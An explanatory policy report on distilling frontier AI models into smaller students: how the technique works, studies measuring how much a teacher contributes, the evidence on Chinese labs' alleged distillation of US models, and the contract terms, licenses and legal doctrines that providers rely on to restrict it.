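# Governing the Distillation of Frontier AI Models into Small Open Models

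## What distillation is and why it raises policy questions

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). Engineers first used the technique to turn large neural networks into smaller ones that cost less to run, and AI companies still do this routinely with their own products. The policy dispute arises because those companies also sell their best models' outputs to the public, so a rival can train on those outputs. If the rival then publishes its model, abilities that cost a great deal to develop become available to anyone.

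A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights, beginning with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on example prompts paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at problems and strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Many recent models write out step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer.

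Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, and can see every probability they compute. A closed model stays on its provider's servers. Outsiders use it through a chat application or an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, and they mostly get back only text.

### Four forms of distillation

In the original form of distillation, described in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a student model to copy all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. An image classifier that correctly recognizes a BMW still gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The difference between those two probabilities reveals something about how the classifier generalizes, which the label "BMW" alone does not.

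A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, though, and the interesting remainder is then too small to influence training. Their remedy was a setting called the temperature, *T*. The network gives each option *i* a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Ordinary use sets *T* to 1. A higher value flattens the distribution. Suppose a model has to complete "She parked her new ..." and knows only three words:

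| Word | Teacher's score | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student's score | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 5 | 95.0% | 78.6% | 3 | 50.6% |
| truck | 2 | 4.7% | 17.5% | 2 | 30.7% |
| carrot | −1 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 1 | 18.6% |

Training compares the two softened columns by cross-entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where *p* is the teacher's probability and *q* the student's. Here that comes to 0.81. The lowest possible value is 0.62, which the student would reach by matching the teacher exactly, and training adjusts the student's weights to close the gap. Where the correct answer is known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term for it, computed at a temperature of 1:

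$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + w\,\big(-\log q_{\text{correct}}^{(1)}\big)$$

The factor $T^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the first term's effect on the weights by about that much. Results were generally best with a low *w*, which made the teacher's predictions count for considerably more than the correct label.

A test on handwritten digits illustrates what distillation can transfer. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network, the student, made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the teacher's probabilities for other digits contained enough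 information about what a 3 looks like.

Google still trains small models on a larger model's probabilities. *Gemma 2* (2024) uses the same cross-entropy objective for the smaller models in that open-weight family. A current Gemma model has a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and saving a probability for each one at every position in the training text would take a great deal of storage. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) therefore keeps only a shortened list per position. On a smaller scale, *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distills a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model into a 1-billion-parameter one on a single graphics processor, using a temperature of 2 and equal weights on the two loss terms.

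All of this requires the teacher's probabilities, which are available only with its weights or its provider's cooperation. The same is true of on-policy distillation, a newer variant in which the student writes the text and the teacher assigns probabilities to it, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the technical form of distillation isn't possible through an API, because the API doesn't expose the right information.

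An API customer can fine-tune a student on the teacher's written answers. The distiller assembles prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the replies, discards the bad ones and runs supervised fine-tuning on the rest. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as the standard approach for closed teachers. The textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the direct mathematical link to the 2015 method. When the distiller sees only the word the teacher chose, the target assigns 100% probability to that word and zero to all others, and the loss becomes the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

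In the three-word example, if a student learns only that the teacher wrote "car", training pushes it away from the other two words in proportion to the probability it currently gives each. The push away from "truck" is therefore almost three times as strong as the push away from "carrot", when it should be weaker. With the softened probabilities, the push away from "carrot" is slightly stronger. Text is a poorer signal per word, but a long answer contains many words, and a reasoning trace contains more and lays out the method of solution. Many US developers now hide their models' traces for this reason, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that favors strong measures against Chinese distillation.

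A teacher model can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a problem, the teacher judges the attempt, perhaps against a written rubric, and reinforcement learning uses that judgment as the score. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 doesn't require a strong model, but some tasks need a very capable grader. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language with every feature intact. Using a teacher as a grader doesn't spare the student's developer most of the computing, because the student must still generate its own attempts, which Lambert points out is the larger part of the computing in reinforcement learning.

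The remaining form uses the teacher to write training tasks, such as exercises, simulated situations for a software agent, and problems with automatic checks. A student can improve by practicing on these without seeing the teacher solve one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleges that Chinese labs used its models for purposes including grading and mass-producing reinforcement learning tasks.

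Of the four, only probability matching needs the teacher's internals. Fine-tuning on answers, grading and task writing all work through an API.

Not everyone counts all four as distillation. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that the word now simply means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, also counts the use of models as judges or verifiers. CNAS's definition is broader still and includes data cleaning, where a strong model removes errors and duplicates from text that somebody else wrote. Lambert thinks most distillation is roughly of this kind and rather benign. A rule that covers only copied answers would miss grading, while one that covers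 every use of a model in a training pipeline would also apply to a company that pays for an AI model to tidy its spreadsheets before training on them.

### Permission, the teacher's weights and the student's size

Public debate about distillation tends to conflate three separate questions: whether the teacher model's provider permitted it, whether the teacher is closed or open-weight, and whether the student model is small and openly released.

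Plenty of distillation is authorized. Google distills larger Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash line, which Toner gave as an example of routine practice. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for making custom-trained versions of its models. Distillation is unauthorized when the provider has forbidden it, usually in terms of service that bar customers from using outputs to build a competitor.

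Providers take no action against much of the distillation that falls between these two cases, even though their terms forbid it or might. Toner describes academic distillation of commercial models as largely accepted so long as the result doesn't compete commercially. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model builders worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider acted against the smaller ones. The practice also occurs outside China. Sokhansanj reports that Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this to one another.

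The harsher labels don't match this distinction. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" as large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary or firms under its jurisdiction, so the same conduct by a Texas start-up would normally fall outside the definition. When three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026, they called distillation itself legitimate and identified the abuse as coordinated extraction, misused accounts and attempts to get around providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

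Most of that complaint does not apply when the teacher's weights are open. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese open-weight model, as the teacher for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The two models split text into different tokens, which would ordinarily rule out comparing their probabilities, so the paper introduced a way to translate between the vocabularies. No provider had an account to suspend or traffic to inspect. A license can still set conditions on how people use open weights, but the owner has few ways to notice a breach.

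Open teachers also matter to disputes about closed ones. If a developer distills a closed model and publishes the student, other developers can distill the student using its full output probabilities. CNAS worries about Chinese labs using this route.

Students range from models that fit on a laptop to some of the largest in existence. Gemini Flash is a lighter, closed model. The Gemma 2 models are small and open, as are the students DeepSeek made from its own open model R1. But several students in the current disputes are large. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Within a week, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built it partly by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses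 China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers answered that evidence was lacking and pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). DeepSeek is also accused, and its V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters (Fortune, 2026).

At one byte per parameter, K3's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, compared with one gigabyte for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma student. Anyone may download K3, but running it takes a server cluster. A policy designed for small models that spread to ordinary computers would miss the most prominent case, and one designed around K3 would offer little guidance on a hobbyist's 2-billion-parameter math model.

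### Who has to decide what

Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training its own model, but the developer still needs the rest of the pipeline. Someone who copies a model's weights, by contrast, has the whole model at once. Much of the political language ignores this difference and treats distillation as theft of a model. Toner's testimony draws the distinction while accepting that there is strong evidence of Chinese distillation. Anthropic objects that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

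The US government's position is also awkward, as *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) explains. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department argued in a copyright case that AI companies make fair use of other people's writing when they train on it. The following week, the security agencies condemned Chinese labs for training on American models' outputs. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the objection is to false accounts and evaded controls, which is roughly how the agencies framed it. On that view, the remedy should target how labs gain access, and training on honestly obtained outputs is a separate matter.

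The provider acts first by setting the terms of use, choosing which customers and countries to serve, and deciding how much each answer reveals. These measures all burden legitimate customers to some degree. A rival developer then has to choose its teacher models and keep records that can later show where its training data came from. Courts rule on particular conduct under existing law. Sokhansanj expects them to find copyright and trade secret claims over ordinary outputs weak, and claims about users who return under false identities after a ban more promising.

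Legislators and regulators can go beyond existing law with sanctions, export controls, or duties on whoever releases a model, but they lack good measurements of how much distillation contributes. The Center for Data Innovation accepts the need for a legal framework but warns that a careless one could criminalize standard academic benchmarking. Downstream users, such as a hospital or software company that downloads an open-weight model, have the least information. They have to decide whether to rely on the model, but usually cannot tell which teachers it had, whether the distillation was authorized, or whether the teachers' safeguards carried over with their skills.

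## Judging how much a model gained from distillation

A student's test score can't show how much the teacher contributed. The student had some ability before distillation, and its developer could have improved it in other ways. A proper estimate needs four scores on the same test:

- *B*: the base model, before distillation
- *A*: the same base after the best available training without the teacher, usually reinforcement learning alone
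- *S*: the student
- *T*: the teacher

$$\text{teacher's contribution} = S - A \qquad\qquad \text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{S-B}{T-B}$$

The share of the gap closed is easier to compute because it requires no extra training run, but it includes gains the base model would have made without the teacher. It can also exceed 100% when the student outperforms the teacher. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. *S − A* is closer to what a court or regulator wants to know, but somebody has to pay for the run that produces *A*, and if that run is done poorly, *S − A* overstates the teacher's contribution.

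The test should also use tasks that were not in the training data. A student model trained on thousands of worked contest problems may solve more contest problems without getting better at anything else.

### Copied style in 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity with ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training their own imitation models. Their base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Their main dataset was ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 examples from the site ShareGPT.

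About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The benchmark results were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 20 to 15 and the smaller LLaMA's from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31.

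The models had mostly learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most imitation data. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. Raters without subject knowledge mistook confident, well-organized answers for correct ones.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and trained on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. So even in 2023 distillation could transfer a particular skill, at least on questions that closely resembled the training data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a better base model would help open developers more than additional imitation data. They also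 noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and had not used the teacher to grade the student's work.

### Reasoning traces in 2025

DeepSeek's R1 is a 671-billion-parameter model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company distilled it into six smaller Qwen and Llama models, using only supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. This was authorized distillation because DeepSeek owned the teacher. The company also ran a comparison that most distillers skip. It took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base used for one of the six models and trained it without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, code and science problems.

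The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024 (a hard high-school math contest with 30 problems), MATH-500 (competition math) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions). DeepSeek did not report scores for the base model before distillation, so the first row uses Alibaba's ordinary chat version of the same model, as measured in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
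|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat version (stand-in for *B*) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone (*A*) | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from R1 (*S*) | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 (*T*) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Teacher's contribution (*S − A*) | 25.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Share of the gap closed | 86% | 77% | 58% |

On MATH-500 the student closed 77% of the gap to its teacher, but reinforcement learning alone did nearly as well, so the teacher contributed fewer than 3 points. On AIME the teacher contributed a little over half of the total gain.

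These figures depend heavily on how good the reinforcement learning was. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base and found that a strong model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on average than the distilled one across the paper's math tests. DeepSeek had found the reverse. An estimate made in 2025 of how much a teacher contributed can therefore shrink when someone finds a better way to train without a teacher.

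The teacher probably matters more for small students than for large ones. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, a math contest, whereas its distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%, so the claim that it "beats GPT-4o" is true for contest math but not for science.

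The s1 project needed far less data. Its researchers collected 59,029 questions, recorded a reasoning trace and answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for each, and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. They removed questions that overlapped with the test sets. Fine-tuning the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. At the time of use, the researchers also appended the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which often led it to recheck its work. This raised the score to 56.7%, close to Gemini's 60.0%. Only about 23 points of the 30-point gain came from training on Gemini's traces, so comparing just the first and last scores would overstate the effect of distillation.

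Only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples had correct answers. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn a way of reasoning. They hypothesize that Qwen's pre-training data already included a lot of reasoning text, and that fine-tuning merely activated an ability the model had.

That hypothesis explains a good part of the difference between 2023 and 2025. LLaMA lacked facts that ChatGPT had, and tens of thousands of conversations could not supply them. Qwen2.5 already had much of the mathematics. *ReJump* (2025) offers some evidence of what such students learn. It maps the structure of reasoning traces, including how a model moves between attempted solutions, and compares distilled students with their base models and teachers. In most cases the students' reasoning was more like the teacher's. This is still a kind of style, but it helped the students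 solve problems. Their individual attempts succeeded less often than the base model's, but they tried more approaches, and more varied ones, and reached more correct final answers.

The training data changed too. ChatGPT's conversations of 2023 mostly showed finished answers, while R1 and Gemini supplied long worked solutions. *The Distillation Game* (2026) separates these two ingredients. It fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers alone, and separately on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

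| Training of the Llama student | GSM8K (grade-school math) | MATH (competition math) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini traces | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude traces | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT traces | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Training on the traces raised scores on the easier test by about 50 points more than training on answers alone, but by 1 to 5 points more on the harder test, where most of the improvement did not require a frontier model's reasoning. The base model scored below 1% on grade-school problems, which also suggests that it was failing to answer in the expected form, so part of the large gain may be better formatting.

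### Data volume, choice of teacher and type of task

More data from the teacher helps up to a point. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained two students on between 16,500 and 88,900 examples and averaged their scores over five benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases in data added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. DeepSeek-Math-7B, which started at 77.9%, gained 2.7 points in total. Similarly, training on all 59,000 of the s1 examples used 56 times as much computing but raised the AIME score only from 50.0% to 53.3%, a difference of one problem.

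Very small students can even get worse with more training data. *AgentArk* (2026) distilled the combined reasoning of several AI agents into a single model. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 0.6-billion-parameter student, moderate amounts of data could help under two of the training methods, but more data often left scores flat or lowered them. Adding agents to the teaching group stopped helping this student after five. The paper attributes this to the student being too small to absorb longer and more varied reasoning.

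The strongest teacher often doesn't produce the best student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. R1 was a poor match for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and Qwen's 4-billion-parameter reasoning model was a poor teacher for a 14-billion-parameter student. Teachers from an unrelated model family also often gave inferior results, so we shouldn't assume that a Chinese lab can improve its own model simply by training it on Claude's outputs.

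A large gap in ability between teacher and student isn't always the obstacle, though. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a weaker teacher produced the better small student on only some tasks. On a few logic tasks, such as identifying formal fallacies, distillation helped little whichever teacher the researchers used. They ran each setting only once, on small test sets, so the result for any single task is uncertain.

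How much a student model gains may depend more on the source of its teacher's strength than on how strong the teacher is. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher's gains from training on a task transferred consistently, while gains from size alone transferred weakly or unreliably. If this holds more widely, a rival can copy the benefits of a frontier lab's later training more easily than those of its enormous pre-training run. However, the experiments used the models' probabilities, which an API customer doesn't get.

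*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) shows how much the measured effect of distillation can depend on the test. Students with fewer than a billion parameters learned to summarize articles from one of two teachers of the same size. On a quality checklist, students of the teacher that wrote out its reasoning scored 18.7 points above their base model, while the other teacher's students scored 0.6 points above it, a gain that could easily be chance. But on a set of 22 short articles, the reasoning teacher's students scored 55 for faithfulness to the source, and the other students scored 74.

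### How far distillation explains Chinese progress

In their joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is reasonable evidence that the companies valued the outputs, but the agencies don't compare a model trained on the outputs with one trained without them. The advisory's list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 also includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1. GPT-5 could have improved later versions, but it can't have contributed to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

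A US official similarly told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as further factors. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement. Lambert, who builds open models and has an interest in keeping distillation respectable, accepts that Anthropic has reason to be concerned about it but "wouldn't say it is a crucial factor" in what the Chinese labs achieve after pre-training.

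The same Reuters investigation, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), is the broadest public look at the practice so far, covering more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

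In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported training a smaller model on plans that GPT-4o had written for groups of AI agents that program together. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distill American models.

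The documents establish that distillation from American models is common in China and has spread from universities into industry, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the leading Chinese models. An academic project's use of ten thousand examples is little evidence of how Kimi K3 was trained, and a lab that wanted to hide its distillation would be unlikely to describe it in a patent. China's commerce ministry said in July 2026 that many US companies had also distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)).

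The number of exchanges doesn't establish how much a model gained either. Lambert estimates that the roughly 16 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks this is enough to meaningfully improve a model, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples and hardly further with 59,000, so a model can gain a lot in one skill from few examples, and many more may add little. Some exchanges are also never used as training data. For instance, the security agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary software development.

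Benchmark trends have a similar limitation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), tracks the American lead over Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 at the latest, so the lead grew while the campaigns were under way, though it might have grown more without them. SCSP is a Washington think tank that wants stronger action against Chinese distillation, but it cautions that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese labs with genuine engineering gains.

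DeepSeek's published scores from successive stages of R1's training are more useful than any of this. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. This raised its score on AIME 2024, a math contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1, which also went through supervised fine-tuning, scored 79.8%. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning traces. If DeepSeek's account is accurate and such traces entered only through the fine-tuning data, they could have improved R1's contest math very little. They could have helped far more elsewhere, since R1-Zero solved 12.2% of the tasks on Aider-Polyglot, a coding benchmark, and R1 solved 53.3%.

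Traces or answers could also have entered during pre-training. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add any intentionally. To test whether reinforcement learning depends on such material, the company applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the chat version. It also scored 18.1% on the 2025 contest, whose problems did not exist when Alibaba trained the base model. Reinforcement learning can evidently produce reasoning without o1's traces, but it remains unknown how much DeepSeek's own base model gained from older OpenAI text.

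A decisive experiment would start from a copy of the lab's model saved just before any disputed data entered training. The lab, or an auditor with access to its systems, would train that model twice with the same amount of compute. One run would use the original data, and the other would replace everything the closed teacher had written or graded with material the lab could have obtained otherwise, such as its own model's verified successes or the outputs of an open-weight teacher. The lab or auditor would then evaluate both models on tests written after the data was collected.

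*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ran a small experiment of this kind. Its student learned long, multi-step tasks while consulting a closed model as an adviser, then succeeded on 59.8% of tests taken alone. When the student trained on its own verified successes instead, without the adviser, it succeeded on 52.1%. The adviser therefore added 7.7 points, but most of the student's ability did not depend on it.

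An auditor should also measure how much more computing the second run needs to catch up, because the agencies' claim is partly about time and money, and two models can reach the same score at very different cost. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to labs short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. Lambert similarly describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. The teacher's contribution is therefore likely to be larger for a lab with few chips than for one with enough to do the reinforcement learning itself.

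The records needed are fairly ordinary: the source of each training example, the name and version of every model that wrote or graded something, and test scores after each stage. Repeating the later training of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would be very expensive, so an auditor would probably work with smaller models and extrapolate. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares several formulas that could help with this. One of them predicts the student's remaining error from the sizes of the student, $N_S$, and the teacher, $N_T$, with a cap on the teacher's:

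$$\text{error} \approx A_S N_S^{-\alpha} + A_T N_T^{-\beta}$$

The constants come from fitting the formula to experiments. Once the student is small enough for the first term to dominate, a larger teacher hardly helps. But these experiments used teachers and students from the same model family, so a Kimi model trained on Claude's outputs would require separate measurements.

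## Writing and enforcing terms that forbid distillation

A provider that wants to stop rivals from distilling its models usually starts with a contract, the terms of service that customers accept before they get access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use these terms to forbid training competing models. Such a ban is easy to write but much harder to enforce in court, mainly because the provider probably doesn't own the text its models generate.

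### What providers forbid

OpenAI's *Services Agreement* of May 2025 forbids business customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers may train a model that mainly classifies or organizes data, as long as they don't distribute or sell it, and they may customize OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. For example, a hospital could train an internal model to sort patient letters by department. If it sold that model to other hospitals, the exception would no longer apply, and it would have to argue that a letter sorter doesn't compete with OpenAI, although the agreement doesn't define "compete". ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to January 1, 2026.

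Anthropic's ban is broader. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from accessing the service to build "a competing product or service", and training a competing model is only one example of that. Anthropic sells a coding agent as well as access to its models, so a start-up that used Claude to build a rival coding tool could breach the terms without training a model. Anthropic tells customers on its help pages that they may train models that don't compete with its own, but it has no standing exceptions like OpenAI's, and customers must ask for approval in doubtful cases.

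Anthropic's wording is weaker than OpenAI's in one respect, because it restricts the purpose for which a customer accesses the service, while OpenAI's restricts what the customer does with the output. A company that used Claude for customer service and decided a year later to train a rival chatbot on the saved transcripts could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose. OpenAI's wording would cover that later use of the transcripts.

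As of April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited customers from developing models that compete with services such as the Gemini API, and from trying to extract or replicate the underlying model. A summary that ConductAtlas stored in May 2026 still lists the ban on competing models. DeepSeek, by contrast, announced when it released R1 in January 2025 that customers could use its API's outputs for fine-tuning and distillation.

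The three American companies also limit access by country, and none offers its API in mainland China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restriction to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, so a Chinese lab can't sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to resell access. A Chinese lab that queries Claude through a reseller therefore relies on a breach of the terms, whatever it does with the answers.

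The contracts also let providers cut off a customer's access, and this is the power they use. Anthropic may suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes the customer has broken the use restrictions, and it owes nothing for the customer's losses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found some account suspensions but no model developer that had tried to enforce its terms by seeking money or a court order.

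### Open-weight licenses

A developer that publishes its weights has to rely on the license to restrict distillation. The MIT license, which DeepSeek chose for R1, lets anyone use, modify and sell copies of the model if they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models, adds a patent license and requires people who change the files to note that they did. Neither license restricts what people do with a model's outputs, so both allow distillation. DeepSeek also states explicitly that users may distill R1 to train other models.

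Meta's licenses for Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) prohibited using the models or their outputs to improve any large language model other than Llama and its derivatives. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta replaced this ban with a requirement that anyone who trains a model on Llama's outputs and distributes it put "Llama" at the beginning of the new model's name. Llama 4 (2025) kept this rule. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission, which affects only a handful of Meta's largest rivals.

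The Llama 3.3 license requires anyone who distributes a model built on Llama 3.3 to begin the model's name with "Llama". DeepSeek built one of its R1 students on Llama 3.3 and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Meta doesn't appear to have done anything about it.

It isn't clear that Meta could enforce its license terms. A license gives permission for something that would otherwise infringe a right, usually copyright. Henderson and Lemley doubt that anyone owns a copyright in model weights, which are numbers that an automatic process produced. If they are right, nobody needs the license, and its conditions have little force except against people who also accepted them as a contract.

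### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim in the US, a provider has to show that the customer accepted the terms and broke them, that the provider met its own obligations, and that the breach caused a loss. Acceptance is the easiest of these to prove. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had terms. Hardly anyone reads such terms, but US courts have long enforced agreements in which the user clicks "I agree".

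Proving a loss that the provider can recover is harder. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to the fees that the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If a rival spent $200,000 on Claude in those 12 months and built a product that took millions of dollars in sales from Anthropic, Anthropic could recover at most $200,000 for breach of contract. OpenAI's 2025 agreement avoids this problem by allowing claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions, and by exempting willful misconduct from the 12-month cap. California law governs both companies' contracts with most customers and doesn't let people limit liability for their own fraud, so the cap in Anthropic's terms wouldn't apply if Anthropic could also prove deception.

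Both companies send claims for damages to private arbitration, but either side can still ask a court for an order to stop the conduct.

Copyright preemption could defeat a provider's contract claim even when the breach is clear and the loss is large. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. It can do so even when the material has no copyright, because the test depends on the type of material, and text is a type that copyright covers. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's contract claim against Bright Data, which scrapes websites and sells the data. As Variant's *License to Distill* explains, the judge accepted that X's terms bound Bright Data. But the only loss X had described came from the copying and sale of posts, and the judge held that the Copyright Act displaced a claim based on that loss.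 X doesn't own its users' posts, and OpenAI and Anthropic are in a similar position because they assign whatever rights they have in outputs to the customer.

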